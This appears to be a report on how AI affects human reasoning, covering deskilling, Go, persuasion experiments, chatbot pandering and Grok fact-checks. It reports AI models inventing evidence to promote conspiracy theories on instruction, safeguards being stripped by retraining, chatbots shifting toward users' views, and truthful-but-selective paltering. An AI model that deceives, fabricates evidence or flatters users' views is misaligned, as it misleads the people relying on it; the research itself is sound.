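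The same doubt applies to two widely reported surveys from 2025. Michael Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that those who used AI more reported weaker critical thinking. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues asked 319 people about using AI at work, and those who trusted it more said they thought less critically about the task. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review that grades such studies, notes that Gerlich's is correlational and has since had a correction, while Lee's depends on what workers said about themselves. Someone who skims an AI's report because the AI is nearly always right may truthfully say they thought less about it, without having lost any ability to think.

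### What happened to Go

The board game Go is a well-documented case of people living with machines that play it better than they do. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Stronger programs followed, and soon anyone could run one at home.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined what this did to human play in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They collected more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman program estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move the program would have chosen. If the chance was 50% after the player's move and 55% after the program's, the player lost five points. A better player would lose fewer points per move.

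Professionals began to make significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these moves became better. Professionals compete without AI, so this is a gain in unassisted ability, and it lasted for years.

Players may simply have memorised the programs' openings. A program also marked their moves, so copying a program's moves would raise their marks even if they didn't understand them. In an essay on the study, Henrik Karlsson reports its estimate that about 40% of the improvement came from moves the programs would have chosen, which players could have memorised. The other 60% came from moves that differed from the programs' choices, where players who had only memorised openings would have had no reason to improve.

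The study compares one period with another, so it can't exclude other causes of the improvement. Still, the timing is consistent with AI being the cause, and professionals do study with these programs. Go is an unusually good subject to learn from AI. A player can try a move, see the program's reply at once, then go back and try another. She also has a strong reason to understand the reply, because she will soon have to play without the program. A civil servant who has AI available every day never has to work without it, and he can't use a program to find out quickly whether his housing policy was a mistake.

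### Whether lost skill matters if the AI is always there

Most people today are worse at long division than their grandparents were, and it does them no harm because they have calculators. Similarly, if a doctor finds more tumours with AI than she ever found alone, and she will always have AI, it may not matter that she has become worse at finding them without it.

This is a good reply for many skills, but some skills are needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if a calculator can do the fractions. Some AI systems will also become unavailable when companies withdraw products, networks fail, or governments cut off one another's access.

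Suppose we set all this aside and give Maria an AI adviser that always works and is always right. She asks it which job to take, which party's housing plan would work and whether her father should have an operation, and she always follows its advice. Her decisions are now excellent. If she believes what it tells her, her beliefs are more accurate too, so the improvement claim is true of her.

It would still be strange to say that she had learned to think better. She can't explain to her brother why the housing plan would work, and if interest rates doubled, she wouldn't know whether it still would without asking the AI again. She also gets answers only to the questions that occur to her. A friend who had worked out the housing question for himself might be wrong more often, but he could use what he had learned on a question about rent or transport.

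*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives a philosophical account of what Maria lacks. On one view of knowledge, reliabilism, a person is justified in believing something if it comes from a reliable source. On a stricter view, she must also be able to grasp the reasons for it. Hila argues that a society needs both kinds of justification, because reliable sources pass knowledge along, but only people who grasp the reasons can produce it. When AI becomes reliable, people have less incentive to understand, so they end up with correct beliefs they cannot justify. If enough people do this, professionals and citizens become less able to do the thinking their roles require.

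One objection is that people have always depended on experts. Hardly anyone can explain why aspirin works, and nobody has time to understand everything they rely on. Hila accepts that people who can't assess a claim may assess its source instead, so the argument applies most to professionals who stop understanding their own subjects. It also assumes that people will use a reliable AI in place of understanding. But the Middlebury students who asked for explanations seem to have ended up understanding more, so whether AI replaces understanding depends on how people use it.

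In practice, Maria cannot tell whether her adviser is always right. If it gets one answer in a thousand wrong and she thoroughly checks a hundred, she has a 90% chance of finding no errors. Checking any answer also requires the kind of knowledge she has stopped acquiring.

A Go player who always deferred to a superhuman program could still lose to an amateur. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat one such program in 14 of 15 games, without a computer's help during play. Researchers had used another program to find a weakness, which Pelrine learned to exploit. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere, and the program did not detect the threat until too late, although a human player would have seen it easily.

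Lee and colleagues described the same danger in offices, as Al-Sibai (2025) reported in *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*. If AI does the routine work and people handle only the exceptions, they get no routine practice, "leaving them atrophied and unprepared when the exceptions do arise." Only some people need to be able to catch a system's errors, but they must be independent of the system and have to learn the job somewhere. If AI takes over a profession's junior work, it may remove the training those people need.

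### Designs that keep people thinking

The most direct remedy is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested this in *Think Before You Accept*. Students on a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight changes to each one. Four suggestions were sound, and four had a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory with fictitious references or a data source unrelated to the proposal. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and others also had to write down why.

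In this comparison of 129 students, having to write a reason for each choice made students better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones, not just more suspicious. Those who had to give reasons accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions and 86% of the sound ones, while those who only had to choose accepted 65% and 81%. The first group made the right choice about 73% of the time, compared with 58% for the second.

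But many of the reasons were shallow, and some students didn't know enough about the subject to see what was wrong. A student who has never heard of a theory can't easily tell that the AI made it up. The result also covers only how well students used AI while they had it. Writing reasons may also teach them to spot flaws in their own proposals, but only a later test without AI could show that.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards better ways of using the same AI tool and tested learners afterwards. Four found gains. Bastani's tutor raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the ordinary chatbot, requiring students to take notes raised them by about 0.13, and a structured sequence of prompts raised them by 0.78. But in one experiment, students given a tutor designed to guide them did no better than those given ChatGPT, and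 in another, written advice stopped some students from pasting in questions but didn't raise exam scores.

A design also has to be one that people are willing to use. When Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) made people decide for themselves before seeing an AI's recommendation, or wait for it, people relied less on wrong recommendations but disliked the designs that helped them most. Yan Lixiang, an education researcher at Tsinghua University, had the same problem in his own course, according to Zhang. Some of his students avoided the AI tools that kept asking them to explain their reasoning and compare answers, because this took too long and ChatGPT would just give them the answer.

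## Whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods

In the film experiments, people adopted wrong answers from a model that did not have the right ones. A government, company or political campaign could also instruct an AI to argue for a claim that it can identify as false. Truth asymmetry is the degree to which an AI persuades people of true claims more easily than of false ones.

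Suppose a chatbot moves people's beliefs *T* points towards the truth when it argues for something true, and *F* points away from it when it argues for something false. If it argues for the truth in a share *q* of its conversations, then:

average movement towards the truth = *q* × *T* − (1 − *q*) × *F*

If *T* and *F* are both 12, people's beliefs improve only if more than half of the conversations argue for the truth. A tool that argues equally well for anything will improve beliefs only if the people who direct it mostly want it to argue for the truth. If *F* is only 4, beliefs improve as long as more than a quarter of the conversations argue for the truth.

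AI could persuade people of truths more easily than of falsehoods because people find arguments for true claims more convincing, perhaps because there is usually more evidence for them. Another possible explanation is that the AI refuses to argue for false claims or argues for them badly. The difference between these explanations matters because developers can change how an AI behaves much more easily than anyone can change how people judge evidence.

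### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence that AI can correct false beliefs comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Many psychologists had thought that facts would do little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because these beliefs satisfy needs such as feeling in control. Costello and his colleagues suspected that the facts people presented had been too general. Someone who thinks the US government planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 may know dozens of details about the towers that a sceptical friend has never heard of, but a language model can answer each of them.

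Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory in a sentence, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which was given their reasons and tried to change their minds. The others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations took about eight minutes.

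In the first experiment, the people who discussed their theory lowered their rating by 16.8 points more than the others. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The researchers contacted the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even people who said the theory was extremely important to their worldview lowered their rating by about 6 points.

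These figures come from the original paper, which had errors in its data. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, reports that the researchers had screened participants inconsistently, and that a mistake in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 they posted corrected data in the study's public archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The main finding therefore looks sound, though the exact figures need some caution.

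Later experiments suggest that the conversations work because of the facts in them. *Just the facts*, by the same three researchers, tested eight variations of the conversations with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* found, with 955 people, that the conversations worked even when participants thought they were talking to a human, so the effect doesn't depend on a special trust in machines. *Dialogues on Democracy* (2026) tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of election fraud, and found that appealing to a person's values worked no better than supplying relevant information. An article on antisemitic conspiracy theories from the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, also attributes the effect mainly to the facts in the model's replies.

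This is encouraging if the truth normally has more facts on its side. But in all these experiments the AI argued only against conspiracy theories, so they could not show whether it would have been less persuasive arguing for one.

### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, made that comparison in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, so their belief could move either way. The researchers then randomly assigned them a model that argued for or against the theory. In all but the third experiment, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence for its side. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

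The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. Average belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The safeguards made almost no difference, as the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was instructed to.

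One participant thought there was a 49% chance that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it, the participant's rating rose to 99%. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, brought the rating down to 10%. Few people moved this far, but the example shows that even a confident rating may be easily reversed.

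People also thought better of the model when it misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments an average of 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also reported getting more new information when it argued for the theory. One reason may be that they already found the theory plausible.

People who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs more, both toward truths and toward falsehoods. Increasing trust in AI would therefore help people who use it to deceive as well as people who use it to inform. Frequent AI users shifted less, and political views made no reliable difference.

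Large changes of mind were more common among people who heard true arguments, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. So the false arguments persuaded many people that a theory might be partly true, while the true ones persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon it.

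The harm was also easy to undo. After the misleading conversations in the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had probably given them false information, and a fresh copy of a model rebutted the AI's claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to nearly 6 points below where it had started. However, this correction came immediately, from a model that could see the whole earlier conversation, and outside an experiment people rarely find out that an AI has misled them.

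Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22. When the AI had argued for the theory, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by at most 9 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say in public because being wrong can damage their reputation. However, participants only said what they would share, and the researchers did not ask them to post anything.

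### More facts, less accuracy

False arguments can persuade as well as true ones because people respond to the amount of apparent evidence and can't check most of it during a conversation. The strongest support for this comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, such as immigration and taxation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged nine minutes. The researchers then used AI to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made, and compared a sample of the AI's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

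The participants judged policies, which are not simply true or false, so the experiments don't directly measure whether AI persuades people of truths more easily than of falsehoods. But they do show how making an AI more persuasive affects accuracy.

Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. Models told to do this moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as possible. On average, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, though fears about AI persuasion often focus on such tailoring.

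They also trained models to persuade. Using 56,283 earlier conversations, they taught a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least twelve replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group therefore doesn't need a large company's resources to make a persuasive AI.

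The table shows how some of these changes affected persuasion and the share of claims that were accurate, both in percentage points.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing the reply with the highest predicted effect (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
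| Telling a large open model to make up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would move people by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. An AI using this combination would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. Multiplying these averages gives roughly 16 accurate claims and 7 inaccurate ones, compared with 5 accurate and 1 inaccurate in an average conversation. A person talking to such an AI has no easy way to tell the accurate claims from the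 inaccurate ones.

The falsehoods don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the conditions they tested, those with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model runs out of accurate claims when it has to produce a great many. The conspiracy experiments also suggest that persuasion doesn't depend on falsehoods. When arguing for a theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims 41% of the time and raised belief by 23 points, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro made them 89% of the time and raised it by 16.

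The effects of these political conversations faded more than those of the conversations about conspiracy theories. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled arguments about politics with an AI without being paid.

### Influence without an argument

AI can also influence people who aren't arguing with it. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* describes an experiment from *Science Advances* in which researchers at Cornell University gave about 2,500 people a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had slanted its suggestions on issues such as the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. People moved towards the assistant's view by about half a point on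 a scale of 1 to 5, even when they didn't accept its suggestions. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the slant or the change in their own opinion. Warning people about bias did little to reduce the effect.

Half a point is an eighth of the length of that scale, or about 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. GPT-4o had a similar effect when it argued for a conspiracy theory, though opinions on the death penalty and beliefs about secret plots are too different to compare closely.

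The Cornell researchers slanted their assistant on purpose, but a model may also have a slant that nobody intended. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) asked 1,912 Americans to read short accounts of a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to new departments of ethnic studies. The accounts came from either Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Readers then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

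People who had read Wikipedia averaged 3.47, and those who had read GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The average was 3.67 when the researchers told GPT-4o to write from a liberal point of view, and 3.36 when they told it to write from a conservative one. The liberal version moved readers of all political views, while the conservative version had a clear effect only on conservatives.

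The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can leave people with different opinions, so making sure every sentence is true does not remove an AI's influence. It doesn't show that GPT-4o led people away from the truth, because Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. Karell told AlphaGalileo, in *AI's hidden bias*, that such effects could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. They could also level off once a reader has absorbed the slant, and the experiment didn't test repeated use.

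The most reassuring evidence concerns people who are trying to find something out. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), 1,147 people in the UK researched two of four political subjects, such as climate change or criminal justice, with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by nearly the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes and the search engine users about 20. Both groups also moved towards progressive views to a similar extent, so the shift was not unique to chatbots.

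In a further test with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a particular side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction affected what people learned. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, but the researchers chose the side at random for each person, so the effects of opposing arguments could have cancelled out in the average. The participants were also looking for information, whereas the model in the conspiracy experiments was told to make the most compelling case it could and was allowed to invent evidence.

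### Where the advantage for truth comes from

In their third conspiracy experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whereas before they had allowed it to invent evidence. The model still argued effectively against conspiracy theories, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but it now raised belief by only 4.6 points when it argued for them. When it argued for a theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%.

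Part of the change came about because the model failed to promote the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was told to. Often it started to set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In that 15%, belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was about two-thirds as large as when it was free to lie.

This gives the best estimate of how much advantage truth itself has. In conversations where the model would have followed instructions to argue either side, and had to be truthful on both, the case against the theory moved people about 3 points more than the case for it. That advantage is modest and only just statistically significant. The participants, whom the researchers recruited separately, were also about eleven years younger on average than those in the earlier experiments, which may explain some of the difference between the experiments.

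Even a truthful AI can mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. This is known as paltering. An AI promoting the theory that NASA faked the first moon landing could accurately say that NASA lost its original recordings, without mentioning that other recordings survive. Someone who checked its claims one at a time would find nothing wrong. In the first two experiments, even the most accurate quarter of the misleading conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

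In the fourth experiment, the results depended heavily on the model. The researchers gave four models permission to invent evidence, and three mostly followed their instructions. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to argue for the theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations, argued against it in 63%, and refused to take part in 16%. As a result, people believed their theory 14 points less after these conversations.

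The table compares the other models. It uses the formula given earlier to calculate how many of a model's conversations would have to argue for the truth for the model to do no harm on average, and it treats every theory as false.

| Model and instructions | Fall in belief when arguing against | Rise in belief when arguing for | Break-even share arguing for the truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o without safeguards, free to lie | 12.1 | 13.6 | 53% |
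| GPT-4o, free to lie | 12.9 | 11.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 11.0 | 4.6 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free to lie | 17.1 | 23.2 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, free to lie | 25.3 | 16.1 | 39% |
| Grok 4, free to lie | 18.5 | 20.9 | 53% |

Most of the asymmetry therefore comes from a model's training and instructions, and a smaller part comes from the truth itself. These models all have successors that may behave differently. But developers can build a capable model that largely refuses to promote conspiracy theories, as GPT-5.2 shows, though they did not do so with the other three.

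An advantage that depends on training and instructions is also easy to remove. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model writes the chatbot's hidden instructions and can leave out the one about honesty. Anyone with a freely available model can retrain it, much as the researchers did to remove GPT-4o's safeguards. A developer could even remove the advantage by accident, by rewarding a model for changing people's minds without checking whether its claims were true.

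A rule to be truthful also works only if the model can tell what is true. GPT-4o could follow it fairly well because people have written a great deal about why the best-known conspiracy theories are wrong. When an answer takes a long time to check, such as whether a new industrial policy will work, the model may be unable to tell reliably which side is right.

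## Whether AI gives a society shared and accurate beliefs

Experiments on persuasion usually follow one person through one conversation. A society's beliefs also depend on whether its members hear the same account of events and whether that account is right. AI could bring people's beliefs closer together without making those beliefs more accurate.

### From the printing press to the chatbot

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls a communication technology converging if it makes people's pictures of reality more alike, and diverging if it makes them less alike. His classic example of a diverging technology is the printing press, which let Protestants spread their ideas far more widely than earlier heretics could. It also let scholars compare texts that a medieval monk could never have read side by side, notice contradictions and argue about them.

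Matthews's best example of a converging technology is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of television sets in use at dinner time showed the news on one of three networks. With so few competitors, no network gained much by being different, and all three relied heavily on official sources. Americans therefore shared a picture of the world, but it had large gaps. In 1961 CBS fired reporter Howard K. Smith for taking the side of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses in the South.

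Matthews thinks chatbots resemble television more than social media. A social media feed shows each user different posts, whereas a chatbot gives much the same answer to everyone who asks the same question, unless they tell it about themselves. For example, after an immigration officer shot Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok whether she had been trying to run him over. Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, but it answered that she had not, which displeased many conservatives in the discussion.

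The philosopher Dan Williams makes a related argument in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (3 March 2026, according to Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?*, 2026). In a passage quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, he writes that social media moved influence away from experts and that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion." He attributes this to commercial incentives, since AI companies hope to make money by selling expert-level intelligence, and a chatbot that gives partisan or false answers is less useful and may get its maker sued.

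Both writers admit doubts. Matthews worries most about sycophancy, because a chatbot that supports one user's delusions does not give everyone the same picture. He also accepts that people who consult a chatbot may not believe it. According to the news site Hvylya, Williams calls his argument highly speculative and bases it partly on his own use of chatbots. A second Hvylya article reports his concerns that experts have their own biases and that chatbots could reduce the variety of ideas in a society.

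Printing split people's religious beliefs, but it also helped to unify their language and government. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* points out that printing helped standardise English around the London dialect and made centralised laws and tax records practical. The article nonetheless predicts that AI will centralise information, because a few companies train similar models on overlapping data and hire from the same few thousand researchers. This affects even people who never open a chatbot. In one study it cites, the share of Google searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72% when an AI summary appeared above the results.

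Whoever controls a widely used chatbot can also change what it tells millions of people at once. In 2025 xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI reversed many of the changes. The episode suggests that a crude attempt to slant a chatbot can ruin the product, but a subtler one might succeed.

Beliefs may also converge only within countries. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (2025) compared the Chinese chatbots DeepSeek, Doubao and Ernie with ChatGPT and Claude, and found that the two groups gave diverging answers. Chatbots could therefore make people's beliefs more alike within China and within America while moving the two countries apart.

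### Whether chatbots moderate people or agree with them

John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (*Financial Times*, March 2026). He used tens of thousands of answers about policy and society from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey, to examine how popular chatbots steer conversations with people of different political views.

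All the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions and towards experts' views. Grok pulled conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek pulled them towards the centre-left by a similar amount. Grok therefore pushed hardline conservatives towards the centre, but pushed most other people to the right. On average, chatbots that knew a user's politics still had a moderating effect on hardliners.

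This kind of analysis can show which way a chatbot steers a conversation, but not whether people hold different views a month later. Moderate views can also be wrong. If one person thinks a vaccine kills one patient in ten and another correctly thinks it kills almost nobody, moving both towards the middle makes the second person's belief less accurate.

Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, seem to have found the opposite. They had a DeepSeek model play characters who each had one of five political identities, from far left to far right, and one of three tones of voice. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT and Grok. They never stated their ideology outright but had instructions to win the chatbot over. A character ended the conversation with one code word if it judged it had succeeded and another if it gave up.

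*AI Pandering* reports in its abstract that the chatbots moved towards endorsing the character's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. They did so most for extreme and confrontational characters. The characters rarely changed their positions, so the agreement came mainly from the chatbots changing theirs.

The chatbots adapted less when the researchers asked them factual questions afterwards. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT gave centrist and liberal characters a plain "no" more than 85% of the time, but gave the most conservative ones that answer only about 60–70% of the time. Otherwise it typically mentioned concerns or allegations before adding that there was no evidence. It said no nearly every time when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, regardless of which character asked.

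Both findings can be true because one compares the chatbot's position with where it started, and the other compares it with the user's position. Suppose political views run from −10 on the far left to +10 on the far right, and a chatbot starts at −1. A conservative at +8 argues it up to +4, and a liberal at −8 argues it down to −4. Bisbee and colleagues would find that the chatbot moved towards both users. Burn-Murdoch would find that it was more moderate than either user, and so pulled both towards the centre.

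If each user then moves a quarter of the way towards the chatbot, they end up at +7 and −7, and the gap between them shrinks from 16 points to 14. If the chatbot had stayed at −1, the gap would have shrunk to 12. In this example, pandering halves the convergence but doesn't reverse it.

The characters also differed from most users because they kept arguing for a clear political position, whereas many people ask one question and leave. Bisbee and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as an upper bound on how much chatbots pander in ordinary use. Some of the agreement was also harmless, since the characters held reasonable views, such as that elections should be transparent, as well as doubtful ones.

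The researchers found a weaker version of the effect in real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the political slant of users' and ChatGPT's wording from −1 to +1, based on terms such as "illegal immigrant" or "undocumented worker". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher. This shows that ChatGPT tended to copy its users' vocabulary, but not that it accepted their claims.

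Developers have no obvious way to reduce pandering. In a Fortune (2025) article about an MIT study of chatbots' answers on elections, the researcher Sarah Cen suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation develop from there. This would give everyone the same starting point, but Bisbee and colleagues found that pandering emerges quickly during a conversation, so later answers might still diverge.

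Either effect may be small across a whole population. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news, and argues that it will remain difficult to change public opinion durably at scale.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People on X can tag an AI bot under any post and ask whether the post is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 such requests in English to Grok and a bot from the company Perplexity between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, report that a revised version of the study puts the total at 1,555,275.

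When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0% of the time. In the revised study, which used 188 posts, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3%.

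In the revised figures, Grok agreed with a professional about as often as two professionals agreed with each other. But the professionals disagreed so often that their ratings are a poor standard for judging accuracy. Many posts mix true and false claims, so two careful people may reasonably give the same post different labels.

Newer results show more agreement on clear cases. Wack and Warren asked one of Perplexity's models to judge posts that Grok had rated in early 2026. Where the Perplexity model could reach a verdict, it matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones.

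Reading the answers also seems to make people's beliefs more accurate. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved accuracy about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded to it differently. Republicans were also much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, while Democrats were more likely to ask Perplexity. If people choose a chatbot by its politics, chatbots will do less to give them shared beliefs.

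Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, examined 169,137 exchanges from the bot's first three months on X and found that its replies typically reached few people. About 77% of the users in their sample appeared only once, though some had probably asked other questions that the random sample missed.

X also has a slower system, Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This makes partisan notes less likely to appear, but it also means that most posts never display one. Wack and Warren found displayed notes on only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check.

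Grok can also confirm that a post is true, which Community Notes cannot do publicly. When Grok gave a true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. Volunteers had written 2,981 notes verifying posts in the sample, but X's rules did not allow any of them to be displayed. Confirming true posts matters because people can wrongly doubt true claims as well as believe false ones. Wack and Warren cite a review of 67 papers which found that people are worse at recognising true news than false news.

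However, only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches, so they were hard to check.

X now also lets AI write Community Notes, combining the speed of AI with the judgement of human raters. Human Progress describes a system that was tested on the live platform for three months. It examined text, images and videos, searched X and the wider web, and drafted notes. Such a system can ease the shortage of writers, but volunteers still have to read and rate the notes.

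AI can also help a group write a statement together. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI system called the Habermas Machine. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that it predicted the group would support, the members criticised a draft, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views often moved closer together. This is good evidence that AI can help people agree, but the researchers didn't test whether the groups' views became more accurate. Accuracy matters when a group has to decide whether a dam is safe, though a fair compromise may be enough when it is deciding how to spend a shared budget.

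### How shared errors shrink a crowd

The average of many people's estimates is often better than most of the individual estimates, because one person's error cancels out another's. This works badly if they all make the same errors. Suppose everyone's errors are about the same size, and *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A crowd of *n* people is then worth:

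effectively independent opinions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding another million people would hardly raise it, because the result can never exceed 1/*r*, which is also about 3.3.

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average tends to be from the truth. If one person's estimate has variance *v*, the average of *n* estimates with correlation *r* has variance *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) / *n*. The average of *m* independent estimates has variance *v* / *m*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the formula.

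Suppose 1,000 people estimate how many homes a country needs to build, and each is typically wrong by 10,000. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by about 300. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average will typically be wrong by about 5,500.

People's errors were never fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. If the correlation before AI was 0.05, the average was wrong by about 2,260 homes. If a chatbot then reduces each person's typical error to 4,000 but raises the correlation to 0.3, the average will be wrong by about 2,190. The average barely improves, even though each person's estimate is much better.

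These correlations are illustrations, and the real effect of AI could be smaller. For example, the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI harmed the average in this way. The formula concerns shared errors, so high agreement does no harm when people agree because they have all found the right answer.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between chatbots. If Grok and Perplexity learned from the same mistaken articles, their agreement adds little evidence that a post is true.

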